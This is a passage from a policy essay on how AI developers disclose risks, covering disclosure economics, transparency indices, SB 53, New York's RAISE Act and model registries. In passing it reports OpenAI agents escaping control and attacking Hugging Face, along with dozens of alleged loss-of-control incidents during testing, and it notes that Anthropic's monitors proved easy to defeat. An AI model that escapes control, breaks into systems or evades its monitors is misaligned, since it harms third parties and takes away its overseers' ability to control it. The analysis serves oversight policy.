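Companies might object that the paperwork is a burden, that rivals could use the dates to predict releases, and that attackers could use the details of a site. Belfield makes the good point that a company planning a run already has all this information, which answers the first objection. For secrecy and security, he suggests giving governments the details and the public a shorter version. For example, a company could state publicly that its security was adequate and tell officials what the security consisted of. That works well for officials, but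 the public would still have to trust the company's statement unless officials published their own verdict.

### The unravelling argument

Two economics papers from 1981, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, argue that companies will disclose what they know even if no law makes them. If customers read silence as bad news, the best company gains by disclosing. Once it has, the companies still silent look worse on average, so the best of those gains by disclosing too. This continues until all but the worst have disclosed.

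Suppose five AI companies have safety scores from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), one company at each score. Each knows its own score, can prove it at no cost and can't lie about it. The public doesn't know which company has which score, so it rates any silent company at the average of all the silent ones.

| Best company still silent | Public's rating of a silent company | What the best silent company gains by speaking |
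|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

In general, if the best silent company has score *k*, the public rates silence at (*k* + 1)/2, and the company gains

*k* − (*k* + 1)/2 = (*k* − 1)/2

by speaking. The gain is positive for every company except the worst. The public ends up knowing all five scores, including the score of the company that never spoke.

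If AI developers usually withheld the results of tests for dangerous capabilities only when those results were bad, the public would need much less help evaluating risk claims. When a developer published nothing about a test, people could conclude that the result was bad, and they would usually be right.

### Why companies stay silent anyway

The argument holds only if disclosure does a company little harm. Suppose instead that disclosing sets a company back the equivalent of 1.25 points, perhaps because rivals learn something from it. Companies 5 and 4 still disclose, since they gain 2 and 1.5 points. Company 3 would gain only 1 point, so it stays silent along with companies 2 and 1. The public then rates all three at 2, which underrates company 3 and overrates company 1. AI developers have trade secrets, so a developer that won't describe its training data may be hiding something bad or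 just protecting an advantage.

The public also has to know that the company has the information. Suppose that half of all companies never ran the test, that their safety is no better or worse than average, and that each score from 1 to 5 is equally common. A company with a 1 or a 2 can now stay silent and pass for one that never tested. Out of ten companies, five have no result and average 3, while two are hiding a 1 or a 2 and average 1.5. Silence is therefore worth

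(5 × 3 + 2 × 1.5) ÷ 7 ≈ 2.6

which is more than a company with a 2 could get by telling the truth. OpenAI's silence in the days before it linked its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face was a real case of this uncertainty. Outsiders could not have distinguished it from the silence of a company that knew.

Finally, people have to notice the silence and draw the right conclusion from it. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in a laboratory experiment, published in 2021 as *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* One player saw a number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully to a second player or stay silent. The second player then guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the first player earned more for a higher guess.

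In theory, players should have shown every number except perhaps 1, but they showed high numbers and often withheld low ones. Many guessers were not sceptical enough when a player withheld a number and guessed too high, as the players who withheld numbers had expected. Guessers did better when the experimenters repeatedly told them the true number after they had guessed.

The public is in a worse position than those guessers, who knew that the other player had seen a number, knew the range, and had nothing else to attend to. People who follow AI news often don't know whether a test exists, and they get feedback months late or never.

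Lying is also impossible in both the theory and the experiment. But a real developer that grades its own model can make it look good without saying anything false, by choosing an easy test. Voluntary disclosure is therefore much more useful if someone outside the company checks it.

### How much the industry discloses

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures how much AI companies tell the public. It scores each company on 100 indicators, worth one point each, covering the resources that went into its main model (such as data, labour and computing), the model itself, and what happens once people use it. The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of those submitted their own reports. For the other six, the researchers gathered public information with the help of an AI agent and checked its findings by hand.

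The average score was 40.7, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the first edition's 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. xAI (now SpaceXAI) and the image company Midjourney came last with 14 each.

The fall in scores is partly an effect of the method. Stanford CRFM's results page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that the researchers changed the indicators for the first time and raised the standard for several of them. But other evidence suggests that companies also became less open. Only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before. AI21 Labs, one of the higher scorers, published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025, which a change of indicators cannot explain.

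The index is a fair test of the unravelling argument because a company that withholds something loses a point in a public ranking. IBM disclosed nearly everything, so by that argument the next companies should have followed. Instead, the five scored members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) came in the exact middle of the table. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from an excellent one.

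Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored much higher than the rest. Business customers probably ask for documentation before they buy, while most people who use a chatbot don't. If so, an attentive audience gets companies to disclose information, as Grossman and Milgrom expected, but the general public isn't attentive enough to have this effect.

A high score doesn't mean that a company's models are safe. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published plans for managing severe risks, including xAI but not IBM. Someone worried about dangerous capabilities would learn more from xAI's plan than from IBM's score of 95.

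The index is more useful for finding subjects on which nearly the whole industry is silent. Wan and colleagues found that companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, how people use the models, and the models' effects on the economy. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero for disclosing basic facts about their models, such as size and design. Silence on these subjects isn't much use for comparing companies, because careful and careless companies alike withhold the information.

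Companies disclosed more about their tests of capabilities and risks, but often not in enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model trained on the questions can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure, so it is safer to treat a published score as closer to a maximum than an average.

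### What the law makes developers reveal

All these scores predate California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to meet them.

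| Duty | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| California: framework for managing catastrophic risks | Reviewed at least yearly | The public |
| California: transparency report on a model | By the time of release | The public |
| California: summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | State officials only |
| California: incident report | 15 days after discovery | State officials; the public gets anonymised yearly totals |
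| California: warning of imminent death or serious injury | 24 hours after discovery | The police or another suitable authority |
| New York: incident report | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred | State officials |
| EU Code: report on a model's risks | By the time of release | The EU's AI Office; the public gets a summary in some cases |
| EU Code: serious incident report | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
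| EU AI Act: summary of training data | By the time of release | The public |

Under SB 53, large developers explain in a framework how they assess catastrophic risks, which thresholds they use, and what they do when a model approaches one. METR notes that the framework's promises are legally binding and that a company can be fined up to $1 million per violation. That is at most about 1% of the cost of developing a leading system, so bad publicity may be the stronger deterrent. Companies may redact passages to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why. This answers the trade-secret objection fairly well, since readers at least know where the gaps are.

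The transparency report summarises a model's capabilities, its limits and the results of safety assessments, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A developer must publish one only when it makes a model available to others. A model kept inside the company, as GPT-6.1 Astra was, appears at most in the summaries of internal risk, which only officials see.

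Officials can't easily pass developers' internal-use summaries and incident reports on to the public, because the statute, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, exempts both from California's public records law. The state's Office of Emergency Services must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to see them. There is a decent security argument for these limits, because a report on how a model got past its safeguards could help someone else do the same. Officials may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after considering trade secrets and security.

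The public will get a yearly report with anonymised totals. The California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the due date of the first report. A total above zero would refute the claim that no frontier model has caused a critical safety incident, but it wouldn't help anyone judge a particular model, since the report won't name models. A total of zero would mean little, because the law's definition of an incident is narrow.

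That definition mostly requires physical harm. The National Law Review describes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury;
- a loss of control that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real;
- a model deceiving its developer in order to subvert safety controls.

Nobody died or was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so that attack meets the definition only if the last of these covers it. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom used an executive order on 18 September to ask for recommendations on extending the definition to loss-of-control incidents like this one.

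Even if a wider definition of a critical safety incident had covered the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it to American state officials, not to Australia. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, so its report to California would have been due by 27 August at the latest. A 72-hour rule like New York's, had it been in force, would have required one by about 15 August. Both dates are well before the 10 September email to Services Australia, but the Californian statute doesn't mention passing reports to foreign governments.

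SB 53 lets developers amend their reports as they learn more, which answers the objection that short deadlines leave companies too little time to find out what happened. Starting the clock at discovery causes a different problem, because a company that never searches its logs will discover little to report. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing past runs. A developer that didn't review them would have met the deadline without reporting the breach, because it would not have discovered it.

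The law also helps officials get information from developers' own staff. According to the summary in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), companies may not punish covered employees who report a substantial catastrophic danger or a violation to the state Attorney General, federal authorities or colleagues with the power to act. The summary doesn't list journalists, so someone who tells the public directly seems to have less protection. An earlier draft of the bill, on the same page, would have required yearly independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed that requirement, which left the public relying on what each company writes about itself.

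The European Code asks for more detail than SB 53 but sends most of it to officials. Its model reports must describe how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, including in building or testing other models. Developers publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce a systemic risk. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

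### Compliance so far

Anyone can check whether a company has published a document. It had become common for companies to publish frameworks before SB 53 required it, although METR listed only twelve companies that had done so, while twenty had promised to at Seoul or since. Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53, published its framework for the new law shortly before the law took effect.

*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found in March that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published any training-data summaries that met the EU's template. The AI Act had required these summaries since August 2025, although the European Commission could not enforce the requirement until later in 2026. Models already on sale by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but all three companies had released newer ones.

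Blankvoort and colleagues reviewed five summaries. Four passed, with the Swiss model Apertus getting top marks, and Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. They conclude that if small teams can write an adequate summary, rich companies can too. This answers the objection about workload but not the one about trade secrets, because an open project like Apertus has none to protect. However, the template asks only for a summary, and companies that think even a summary reveals too much should say which part does.

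The missing summaries affect risk claims as well as copyright disputes. Whether a model was trained on biological sequences, for example, is some evidence of how much it could help someone working on a pathogen.

The public can't check whether developers comply with the confidential duties, and a lawsuit suggests that officials may know about many more incidents than the public does. On 16 November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27.

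OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand such behaviour, and that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major laboratory has. In the reply quoted in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the spokesperson doesn't address the two figures. They are still allegations, and the 50 or so undisclosed incidents may have been minor. California also argues in the complaint that OpenAI's lack of transparency hides the true extent of its violations. This follows the unravelling argument in treating silence as a sign of bad news, but a prosecutor also has an interest in interpreting it that way.

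The most thorough assessment of SB 53 so far comes from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 10 November 2026) presents the law as a way out of the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues had described. California trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies then verify their claims. The evidence should help lawmakers write better rules later.

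Disclosure by developers currently relies more on trust than on verification. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues think California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They expect early decisions, including how detailed companies' frameworks must be and how officials sort through incident reports, to shape the state's approach for years. This seems right, because if officials accept vague frameworks in the first few years, companies will treat them as the standard.

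Several contributors took new jobs after finishing their work on the report. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-wrote the 2023 registry proposal, is now at Anthropic. One of the advisers is at OpenAI, and one of the writers works for the Californian office that receives incident reports. The report's call for more incident reporting doesn't obviously favour AI companies. Still, few people understand these laws well, and many who do end up working for AI companies or the government.

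### Proposals for internally deployed models

California and the EU both ask developers about internal use, but neither specifies what they should disclose. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, by Jacob Charnock and three co-authors, proposes a list of what to disclose. The paper focuses on models that do sensitive work inside a developer, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the company's core systems. It includes models that are also on sale, because a public model can do just as much damage when it has access to the company's own code.

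| Category | Sample items |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Whether the model belongs to the same family as a public one; its scores on tests of AI research and programming; any large jump over public models, for instance in hacking; its share of the computing used to run models internally |
| Usage | What tasks it does; whether it works without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days; what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews |
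| Safety mitigations | How the company monitors the model; whether it has tried to fool its own monitors; results of tests for misaligned behaviour |
| Governance | Which uses the company forbids; roughly how many employees have access, and how senior they are; how staff report incidents |

Answers to these questions would settle some of the uncertainties described earlier. For example, a statement about capability jumps over public models could have shown whether an internal OpenAI model reached the High threshold for AI self-improvement before GPT-6.2 Astra did. Knowing that an internal model is a larger version of one on sale would also help people judge how far results like those of the biology trial apply to the internal model.

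One objection to disclosing the capability items is that it could encourage companies to race. If a company revealed that it was moving much of its computing from customers to internal research, rivals might feel they had to do the same. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose publishing only rounded or relative figures, or giving the exact ones to regulators in confidence. They would also let companies tell regulators about a model's family first and the public after a short delay, so that rivals don't learn of a new model long before its release.

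Whether disclosure would make rivals race depends on what they believed beforehand. Seeing the real figures might lead a company to speed up if it had underestimated a competitor, or to slow down if it had overestimated one. Nobody knows which reaction is more common, so it makes sense to keep exact computing figures confidential for now. But the objection doesn't apply to most of the list. Learning which uses a company forbids, for example, gives a rival no reason to speed up.

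Companies worry that disclosing how they use their models will reveal how they work and make them look reckless. A general description ("we use the model to write code and generate training data") reveals little that companies haven't already announced. Charnock and colleagues admit that they can't fully remove the risk to a company's reputation, but they don't need to. If a developer lets a model change its training software for days without any human review, regulators and the public have good reason to be concerned, and preventing that concern is not a legitimate use of secrecy.

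Security is the best argument for secrecy about safeguards. Exact details of how a company monitors its models would help an attacker evade the monitoring, and might help the models do so too, since developers train them partly on text from the internet. METR's test of Anthropic's monitors shows a sensible compromise. The public learned how easy the monitors were to defeat, which people need to know to judge the company's safety, while only those who could fix the weaknesses needed the exact method.

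Governance disclosures carry the smallest risk because the proposal would have developers disclose only roughly how many people have access to a powerful internal model and how senior they are. A list of everyone with access would be valuable to a spy.

Testing internal models often enough may be the most expensive part of disclosure. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting scores after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner, and argue that companies already run these tests for their public releases. They concede that the best models may be close to the maximum score on some tests. Once a model reaches the maximum, scores on that test can't show whether the next model is much more capable.

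Other recent proposals focus on AI that helps build AI. In October, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the aim as giving Washington a closer look at AI's role in that work. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants both the public and the government to see more of this work. Its staff argue for this in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues), where they look for measures that would impose little burden even if automated AI research never becomes dangerous. Disclosure fits that standard well because developers that track their own progress already have most of the figures.

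Developers have asked for something similar. OpenAI's policy blueprint of June 2026, quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, calls for standards that would give policymakers "ongoing visibility" into progress towards self-improving AI. On 30 November, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed compulsory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or deploys it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Companies know their own costs best, so these requests are decent evidence that they could bear the duty, but not evidence that they would tell the public what they are willing to tell officials.

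California may act first. Newsom's experts published their recommendations on 18 November. They want wider incident reporting, independent verification from training to deployment, and transparency about AI that designs its own successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). None of this is law yet. The legislature returns on 7 December, as Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through on the plan.

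## Registries of developers and models

Anyone can collect the safety reports that AI companies publish, but those reports won't show how many companies should have published one. A *registry*, an official list on which developers or models above a set threshold must appear, can provide that number. An entry can be as short as a name and an address.

A licence differs from registration because applicants must meet a standard, as doctors do, and officials can refuse or withdraw it. A developer can register just by filing a form. A safety report describes a particular model, and companies can publish such reports without anyone keeping a list of the models that need one. METR's list of companies with published safety plans is closer to a registry, but it is voluntary. Readers can infer little from a company's absence, since the company hasn't broken any rule.

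### What a complete list adds

A registry of developers lets readers compare the number of safety reports with the number of developers. Suppose nine developers each report that none of their models has crossed some danger threshold. Without a registry, a reader sees nine good results out of nine. If a registry lists twelve developers, the reader sees nine out of twelve and can ask the other three why they haven't reported.

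Knowing the number of developers helps with the earlier calculation. For a person unsure whether there were three or ten silent developers, the chance that at least one had crossed the threshold was about 27%. A registry showing three would lower that to 14%, and one showing ten would raise it to 40%, so seeing a registry may well leave a person more worried. A registry also can't count developers that should have registered and didn't.

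A registry would also let a single journalist find every registered developer that hasn't published, though it wouldn't make the reasons any easier to work out.

Medical researchers have had this problem for much longer. If ten teams test a drug and only the three with good results publish, doctors see three successes and no failures. ClinicalTrials.gov, a public American database that opened in 2000, lets researchers enter a trial and its main outcome before they have any results. From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish new trials that researchers had not registered at the start.

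Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared results from before and after the change in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015). They examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later.

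Registration plausibly caused much of that fall, but ordinary care for heart patients also improved, which left new treatments less room to do better, and researchers may have found the most effective drugs first. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out two other explanations, because researchers used placebos about as often in both periods and company funding made no difference to the results.

Kaplan and Irvin's study is weak evidence for an AI registry that only lists names. Registration can reveal unpublished trials and hold researchers to the outcome they named in advance, but the study's figures come from published trials, so they mostly concern the second effect. In nearly half of the later trials, some other heart-related measure did improve, and a researcher free to choose could have presented that as the main result. The study better supports a registry in which developers state before training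 which tests they will run and what result would count as dangerous. None of the AI registries below collects quite this information.

### Two proposals

The 2023 proposal by Hadfield and colleagues would require developers to register any model above a threshold of size and capability, set near or slightly above GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The developer would confidentially tell a secure government office the model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not have to hand over the model or the data itself. The law would forbid anyone to deploy or use an unregistered model above the threshold, so customers would want evidence of registration before buying. A developer that filed false information could lose its registration.

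Hadfield and colleagues present registration as much lighter than licensing. It is lighter when a developer first registers, because officials could not refuse one that filed honestly. But if a model lost its registration, using it would become unlawful, much as if the company had lost a licence.

McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, worked the idea out in detail. Hadfield is one of the authors, and her two co-authors from 2023 collaborated on the work, so the proposals are more like a draft and its revision than two independent opinions. A developer would have to register a model that met any one of these conditions:

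- at least 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute;
- at least 10¹⁴ tokens (words or pieces of words) of training data;
- at least 10¹² parameters active while the model runs;
- at least 10²³ FLOP, if the training data came mainly from a high-risk field or the model had proved able to make dangerous work in one easier for newcomers.

The high-risk fields are nuclear technology, chemical weapons, biology, cyber-attacks, and AI that can copy or improve itself. The condition covering these fields is included because a small specialised model can be dangerous without being generally capable. McKernon and colleagues offered the numerical thresholds as an example that would exclude every model deployed before 2024 and include the next generation, and they expected governments to keep revising them.

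The developer would register a model before giving the public access to it. The entry would cover the company, the model's size, training and security, and the results of the developer's own tests. The developer would confirm or update the entry twice a year, and officials would keep nearly all of it confidential.

McKernon and colleagues propose limiting paperwork by letting developers register related models as a family. The developer would describe the most capable version in full and only name the others. A new version would need its own full entry if it exceeded the previous best by, say, 20% in size, compute, data or a tested dangerous capability, or if enough time had passed.

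The compute rule is the weak point. If GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 had belonged to one registered family, the rule would not have required a full entry for GPT-5, the stronger model, because OpenAI used less compute to train it than GPT-4.5. The capability rule might have required one, but McKernon and colleagues admitted that reliable tests for it did not yet exist.

| | Hadfield and colleagues | McKernon and colleagues |
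|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Size and capability near or slightly above GPT-4 | Any one of four numerical conditions |
| Timing | Before anyone deploys or uses the model | Before the public gets access, with updates twice a year |
| Publicity | Confidential, though officials could share what isn't a trade secret | Confidential, except that anyone can check whether a developer has registered a model |
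| Penalty | A ban on using unregistered models; substantial penalties for false filings, including loss of registration | Fines for businesses that use unregistered models; fines for developers, set as a share of turnover or a daily sum |

Both proposals rely on customers for much of the enforcement. McKernon and colleagues compare this to the rule that banks must check who their clients are. A phone maker or search engine that could be fined for using an unregistered model would insist on seeing the registration, though they don't expect officials to prosecute everyone who uses a chatbot. Medical journals had similar power over researchers, who needed to publish. Customers can't enforce registration when a developer uses its model only inside the company.

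A registry that developers join just before release would also have omitted both GPT-6.1 Astra and the prototype behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. McKernon and colleagues concede that a model can cause harm during testing, and their examples from other industries support earlier registration. American companies must register a new drug before human trials and a pesticide before they manufacture it.

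They chose the later date because early figures are unreliable and an earlier date would make developers file for many experimental models that the public never sees. That was a reasonable tradeoff in 2024. Since the incidents of 2026, the experimental models seem to be the ones officials most need to know about. A short notice at the start of a training run, giving a name and the expected compute, would take the developer very little effort, and the developer could correct the figures later.

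If the public check works like a search box, a person who types in "GPT-6.2 Astra" can learn whether OpenAI has registered it, but can't search for models they have never heard of or see how many models there are. To show the total, the office would have to let people browse the whole list. McKernon and colleagues may intend this, since they call for a public database of registered models with an identifier for each, but elsewhere they describe only a search. They have good reason to keep the location of a developer's chips and the results of its tests confidential, but publishing the models' names would reveal much less.

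### New York's register of developers

New York has something close to a registry, though it lists companies rather than models. On 10 November 2026, the state opened a portal where companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic must register by 1 January 2027, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). DIGIT, an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, runs the portal.

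The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Only large frontier developers have to register, meaning those that, together with companies under common control, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must still report critical safety incidents and publish basic information about each model they deploy.

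The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the section of state law on registration, requires a developer to give its names, main address, New York offices, owners and three contacts. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more, or has done so in the past five years. Developers renew the filing every two years, or sooner if something important changes, and share the cost of running the state office that handles the filings.

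Large frontier developers must have a current filing to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, so the duty to file can begin before a model's release, earlier than under McKernon and colleagues' proposal. But developers don't have to list their models on the form, so OpenAI's entry would have been the same whether or not GPT-6.1 Astra existed.

DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed. The law bars it from publishing their contact details but not from naming their owners, so the list could also help people check who has a financial interest in a company's claims. The publication requirement takes effect with the rest of the law on 1 January.

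The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing. A full year of penalties would total $365,000, or 0.07% of revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. McKernon and colleagues cite Europe's data protection law as a model for fines, and its maximum fine of 4% of turnover would be $20 million for the same company. The Attorney General can separately seek up to $1 million for a first violation of some duties and $3 million for each later one. Those duties include sending required documents to the state, which might cover registration, but National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* treats the daily penalty as a separate provision. A state spokesperson declined to explain how New York would act against companies that fail to register, The Paypers reported.

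OpenAI and Anthropic will probably register regardless of the fine, because the embarrassment of failing to register would hurt them far more than paying $1,000 a day. The low penalty matters more for a company that wants to avoid attention.

### Europe, China and the revoked American rule

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of New York's threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets that condition or the provider learns that it will. A company usually knows how much compute it has allocated to a training run, so it can often notify the Commission before the run ends. The provider can argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can reject that argument.

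The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of these models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Unlike New York's list, this one would name models. The Act sets no deadline for the first edition, so a missing list isn't evidence that no company has notified the Commission. The EU keeps a separate database of AI systems for sensitive uses such as education and policing. McKernon and colleagues describe it as mainly a contact directory, and it wouldn't help anyone count frontier developers.

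McKernon and colleagues trace China's system to 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, which the government later extended to generative AI, and describe its main purpose as managing the effects on public opinion. Providers whose services can influence opinion or mobilise people must file basic details and a security self-assessment. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply this requirement to services available to the public in mainland China. The internet regulator publishes the names of services that have completed the process, and it counted 302 at the end of 2024.

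In practice, a company has to satisfy officials about security before it launches, so the Chinese filing is closer to a licence than to a registry. It also gives the public more names than any American system has. But the list covers only services offered to the public, so a laboratory that offered none could train a model far larger than any of the 302 without having to file under these rules.

The United States briefly required companies to report AI training to the federal government. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ if they were trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies had to report planned training as well as finished models, along with their security measures and the results of safety tests. The order also covered computing clusters able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly the top speed of 100,000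 Nvidia H100 chips.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed implementing the executive order's reporting requirement through quarterly reports covering developers' plans for the next six months. McKernon and colleagues considered quarterly filing too burdensome and preferred twice a year. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. Under the proposed rule, officials would probably have known about a model like GPT-6.1 Astra from the planning stage, but the public would not have, because the reports would have been confidential.

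### Who has to register

The table below applies these rules to five cases. In the first four, the developer trains a model above every compute threshold in the table. "Foreign" means foreign to the authority concerned. Some answers depend on how officials read the law.

| | New York (from January 2027) | European Union | China | US order (revoked) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company with products | Must register; the public can see the company but not its models | Must notify; the public list should name the model | Must file for services to the Chinese public; the public can see them | Had to report; the public could not see it |
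| Start-up with a very large training run and no revenue | Need not register | Must notify if it will put the model on the EU market; the list should then name it | Nothing to file until it serves the public | Had to report; the public could not see it |
| Foreign open-weight developer | Must register if its revenue is high enough and it makes the model available in New York; the public can see the company | Must notify if it puts the model on the EU market; the list should name it | Files only if it serves the Chinese public itself; the public can see the service | Probably exempt, unless it trained in the US |
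| Government project | Exempt, though a large contractor may have to register | Exempt if for military, defence or national security use | Nothing to file unless it serves the public | Exempt; the duty fell on companies |
| Firm that adapts an open-weight model | Exempt unless it uses more than 10²⁶ operations itself and has the revenue | Usually exempt; must notify if it uses more than a third of the original compute | Must file or register if it serves the public; the public can see the service | Exempt unless its own training passed the threshold |

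The start-up Safe Superintelligence is the most worrying case, because the public knows less about it than about any other frontier developer and it could stay off every public list. It seems to have no product, so New York's revenue test would exclude it even if it has begun a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. Nvidia's revenue would count only if Nvidia controlled the company, and an investment doesn't by itself give control. Safe Superintelligence would have to notify the EU if it planned to sell there. The revoked American order would have covered it, but its reports would have been confidential.

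A revenue test is partly justified. McKernon and colleagues warn that heavy reporting can overwhelm small firms, and New York's law also requires registered developers to help pay for the office. But an organisation that can afford a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP has the resources to submit its name and address. New York could keep the test for its more demanding duties and drop it for registration, perhaps exempting developers without revenue from the office's costs.

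Open-weight models raise a problem of measurement. DeepSeek's published figures for its V3 model, released in late 2024, are 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. A common estimate takes six operations per active parameter per token:

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

V3's training compute was a third of the European threshold and about a thirtieth of New York's. Newer models are probably larger, but V3 shows that a well-known developer can release a strong model without reaching either threshold.

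A firm that adapts someone else's model is hard to classify. Suppose a developer publishes a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and a second firm uses 10²⁴ more to remove its safeguards. In New York, a model's total compute includes both the original training and later changes, so the altered version is still a frontier model. But a firm is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. The second firm used only 1% of the threshold, so it seems not to qualify. Under European Commission guidelines, a firm that modifies a model counts as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute, which here is about 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations.

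Leaving out small firms that adjust existing models is sensible when a registry is meant to count frontier developers, because a list that included them all would soon be useless. It is less sensible when the registry is used to judge danger, because removing safeguards takes very little compute and can make a model much more dangerous. A person who sees the original developer on the list learns nothing about altered copies of its model.

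Registries everywhere record almost nothing about government AI projects. New York's law defines a "person" to include only nongovernmental bodies, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. Governments have reasons to keep military projects secret. Even a registry with perfect compliance would therefore support only a claim like "no registered company has built X", and not the broader claim "nobody has built X", which also covers armed forces.

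### Developers that stay off the list

One objection to registries is that companies that follow rules will register, while projects with something to hide will not. Hadfield and colleagues accept most of this, and expect most, if not all, of the developers that comply to mean no harm. They reply that a rule that is easy to follow separates scrupulous developers from the rest, and that evading it gives law enforcement a reason to look more closely at a developer.

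This reply works only once somebody has noticed the developer. A registry that omits a secret project looks the same as it would if the project didn't exist. The reply therefore depends on how well other methods can find undeclared projects.

Outsiders' chances of noticing a training run before it reaches a registry's threshold depend on how high the threshold is. They could probably find the site with 10,000 H100s from the earlier example if nobody was hiding it, and they would have time to notice it because the site would need about nine and a half months to reach New York's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. It would pass the European threshold of 10²⁵ in about 29 days and reach 10²³, McKernon and colleagues' figure for models in high-risk fields, in about seven hours. Lower thresholds cover more of the models that could be dangerous, but officials would have to rely much more on developers' honesty.

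A developer near a threshold may also be missing from the list because it doesn't have to register. Suppose outsiders estimate that a model took 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, and their estimate could easily be off by a factor of 2.2, the average error of one of Epoch AI's methods. The true figure could be from about 0.7 to 3.3 × 10²⁶. If the developer hasn't registered in New York, it may be breaking the law or below the threshold. A private company's revenue can be just as uncertain.

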